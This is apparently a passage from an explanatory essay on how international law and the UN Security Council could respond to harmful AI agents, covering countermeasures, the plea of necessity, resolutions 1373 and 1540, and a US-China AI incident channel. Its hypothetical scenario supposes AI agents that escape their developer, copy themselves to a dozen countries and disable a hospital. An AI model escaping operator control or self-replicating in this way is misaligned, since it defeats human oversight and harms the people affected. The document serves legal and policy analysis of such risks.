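B might freeze A's state assets or suspend a treaty on air travel. It could also enter the company's servers remotely and switch off the agents, even though doing so might ordinarily violate A's sovereignty. This would be the most useful response because it could stop the harm directly. But B would have to avoid damaging the servers, since a cyber operation that causes physical damage can itself be a use of force. B can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling A's diplomats or, if its trade agreements allow, banning the company's products.

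Most of these measures work slowly, and a small country's sanctions are unlikely to change policy in Washington or Beijing. Help from allies would make these measures more effective, but the Commission left open whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures. In 2019 Estonia argued that they may in response to cyber operations, and France disagreed.

Countermeasures are also available only against a state that has broken the law. If the agents have copied themselves to a dozen countries whose governments are doing their best, B cannot use countermeasures against any of those countries. It might instead rely on the plea of necessity in the Commission's articles, which is separate from the necessity requirement that limits self-defence. The plea allows a state to breach an obligation, even to a country that has done nothing wrong, if this is the only way to protect an essential interest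 from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair the other country's essential interests, and the plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. B might therefore be able to shut down copies of the agents in an innocent country, but not bomb the building they run in.

The plea would be much less useful against a training run that had harmed nobody. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's argument that ecological dangers justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The judges accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but held that fear of a possible one was not enough. A government worried about an unfinished AI system would find it very hard to prove that disaster was certain.

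### What could the Security Council require?

The Council could turn the general duty of care into specific obligations for every state. It has already legislated in this way twice, on terrorism in resolution 1373 and on weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540.

| | Resolution 1373 (2001) | Resolution 1540 (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 17 days after the attacks, with no public debate | Months of negotiation and an open debate |
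| Definitions | None of terrorism | "Non-State actor", "means of delivery" and "related materials" |
| First national reports | Due within 90 days | Due within six months |
| Monitoring committee | No end date | Two years at first, now until November 2032 |
| Human rights | Mentioned only in connection with refugee status | Not mentioned |

In September 2003 President George W. Bush called for what became resolution 1540, and the permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves before showing it to the rest of the Council. On 22 April 2004 dozens of other countries spoke in an open debate. Several feared that a Chapter VII resolution might later be used as an excuse for force, as older resolutions had been over Iraq a year earlier. The sponsors dropped a reference to interdicting shipments after China objected, and Britain and the United States assured the other members that the text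 did not authorise force. The final text preserves states' rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties. The delay gave governments time to find problems, but it didn't answer the objection that fifteen states were making law for everyone.

Monitoring of both resolutions depends heavily on governments' own reports. The committee for resolution 1540 has a small group of experts who record each country's laws, but it does not investigate violations. More than 180 states have submitted at least one report. The terrorism committee gained a larger staff of experts in 2004, who visit countries with their consent. Both systems are better at checking whether a law exists than whether states enforce it.

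Resolution 1540 may already cover one danger from AI. It requires states to control technology that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, if that technology is on their national control lists. A government could add an AI model that designs pathogens to its list. But the resolution does not cover AI agents that escape from their developer and disable a hospital.

A new resolution could require every state to name an authority that developers must report serious incidents to within a few days. Developers would also have to keep records that let investigators trace an agent to its operator. The authority would need the power to order a shutdown, and it would have to warn any country at risk. The duty to warn has a good precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents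 that might affect other countries.

The Security Council could define an AI incident by its effects, such as deaths, the loss of an essential service, or an agent running outside its operator's control. It should not simply order governments to suppress "dangerous AI", because they could apply the phrase to a competitor's product or a service that dissidents use, much as some did with "terrorism". It should also require governments to comply with human rights law and let courts review shutdown orders. Finally, it should make clear that a duty to report incidents is not permission to monitor users' private conversations.

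An end date would be a bigger change, because the duties in both resolutions are permanent, even though the Council has to renew the committee for resolution 1540. If duties on AI expired after three years unless the Council renewed them, any permanent member could end them with a veto, even if they were useful and its reasons had nothing to do with AI. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

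To prevent a government from later using the resolution to justify an attack, the Council could state that it was acting under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force. It did so in several sanctions resolutions on Iran and North Korea from 2006 onwards.

Agreement on any such resolution looks unlikely. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Donald Trump repeated in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of the technology. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the UN to have a central role, but China might not accept binding orders about its own laboratories. The duties in resolutions 1373 and 1540 fell mostly on other states, whereas rules on advanced AI would fall most heavily on companies in the United States and China,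 which both have vetoes. If the Council acts only after a disaster, it may again write permanent rules within days. Governments could reduce that risk by negotiating a draft beforehand.

### Keeping an exceptional claim narrow

A government may still decide that only force will stop the agents. How much the law then changes will depend partly on how that government words its claim. Brunnée and Toope recommend two narrower claims. The German and Belgian one would seldom help B, because no armed group has taken territory from A.

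The claim limited to hosts that refuse to act would suit the runaway agents better. B would have to show that A knew about the agents and could stop them but would not. A government that was trying and failing would be safe from attack. But Brunnée and Toope also want any rule to apply to rich and poor countries alike, so the United States and China would have to accept it for their own data centres.

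Brunnée and Toope notice that governments invoking the test write that states "must" be able to defend themselves, which is a policy argument, rather than that they "can", which would be a legal claim. They still praise these governments for giving their reasons openly, since other states can then respond to those reasons instead of guessing at them.

Another safeguard is a finding of fact by the Security Council. In resolution 2249 the Council recorded that Islamic State controlled territory in Syria, and Brunnée and Toope value such findings because several governments have to deliberate before making one. In an AI emergency the Council could establish who operated the agents, whether they were still running and whether the host had refused to stop them. But a host with a veto could block the finding. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons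 without a Council vote, and did so in Syria in 2013. There is no equivalent for AI, since the UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research rather than investigate incidents.

B could also name its target and set an expiry date in its Article 51 letter. It might limit itself to the machines running one company's agents, and promise to stop when the agents stopped or after 30 days, whichever came first. A deadline, which Brunnée and Toope do not propose, would help prevent an open-ended deployment like the American one in Syria. B could extend the deadline, but it would have to justify the extension in writing.

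Limits that a government announces for itself may not last. Brunnée and Toope speculate that the Obama administration published its legal framework in December 2016 partly to restrain the incoming Trump administration. In 2026 the Trump administration's legal adviser quoted his Obama-era predecessor to support a much broader argument about Iran.

A claim can also be so narrow that it gives other states no rule to accept. Some commentators called the German argument a "lex-ISIL", a special law for one armed group. An argument this narrow does little damage to the general ban on force, but the next government to use force can say that its enemy is exceptional too.

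The easiest reform would be to publish Article 51 letters promptly, since the UN could send each one to all 193 missions within a day. The drawback is that states could no longer say they had not seen a new claim, so others could treat their silence as acceptance sooner.

### How to object, and why small states often don't

A government can prevent others from reading its silence as consent by sending a short reply. It can sympathise with the victim and condemn the company without accepting the legal argument. It should specify the argument it rejects, because a general appeal for restraint leaves its legal view unclear. Asking the UN to circulate the reply as an official document makes it harder to overlook. Security Council members can also explain their legal position when they vote.

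A state that objects early may also exempt itself from a new customary rule. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, it must object clearly and persistently while the rule is forming, so one letter would not be enough. The exemption does not apply to peremptory norms.

Small foreign ministries often say nothing even when they disagree. Azaria warns that simply urging governments to "speak up" about every incident ignores the drawbacks and the realities of diplomacy. The government legal advisers who answered her anonymous survey had between them experienced all eleven reasons for silence that she listed. Nobody from the Asian and Pacific group had answered, so the results may miss difficulties that are common there. A mission with a handful of diplomats may have no lawyer free to study a letter, let alone an engineer who can check a claim about AI agents. Its government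 may also depend on the state using force for aid or protection.

Azaria recommends teaching diplomats when they need to object and how to word the objection. Small states can also share the work by adopting joint positions. In 2024 the African Union adopted one, on behalf of 55 members, on how international law applies in cyberspace. A similar statement on self-defence and AI would give each government something to cite in an emergency. But it might not cover an unexpected claim, and large groups tend to agree on general language.

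A state could instead declare in advance that its silence about any Article 51 letter never means acceptance. This would take almost no effort and would be useful evidence of what its silence meant, but it might not be conclusive. Azaria says that the weight of any explanation for silence depends on its credibility, and a state that later helped with the strikes described in a letter would undermine its own declaration.

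### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Many of these disputes would depend on when the host government learned of the danger and what it did next. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the agreement came out of trade talks led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Their teams had already held one session on the risks and benefits of AI and planned another by the end of November.

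*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to "SI incidents" (the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence") and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent said later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

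The channel is weak mainly because neither government reliably receives the information it would need to pass on. Delo points out that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline for reporting. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on reporting procedures but is not a regulator.

Governments also have a legal reason to hesitate. After the Corfu Channel judgment, a state that receives a warning can hardly claim ignorance, and a state that reports its own company's accident admits that it knew. This makes the communication channel valuable to a victim state, but it may tempt the host state to delay. The two governments could agree that a report is not an admission of fault, but they would still need somebody to answer the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart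 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent said talks in Shenzhen would create it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met there in the middle of the month, Bessent announced a different result, that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

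Relations then worsened. The United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and warned American companies about the risks of operating in China, which Beijing called "malicious smearing". In early December, WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. Neither government appears to have announced by then that the incident channel was open.
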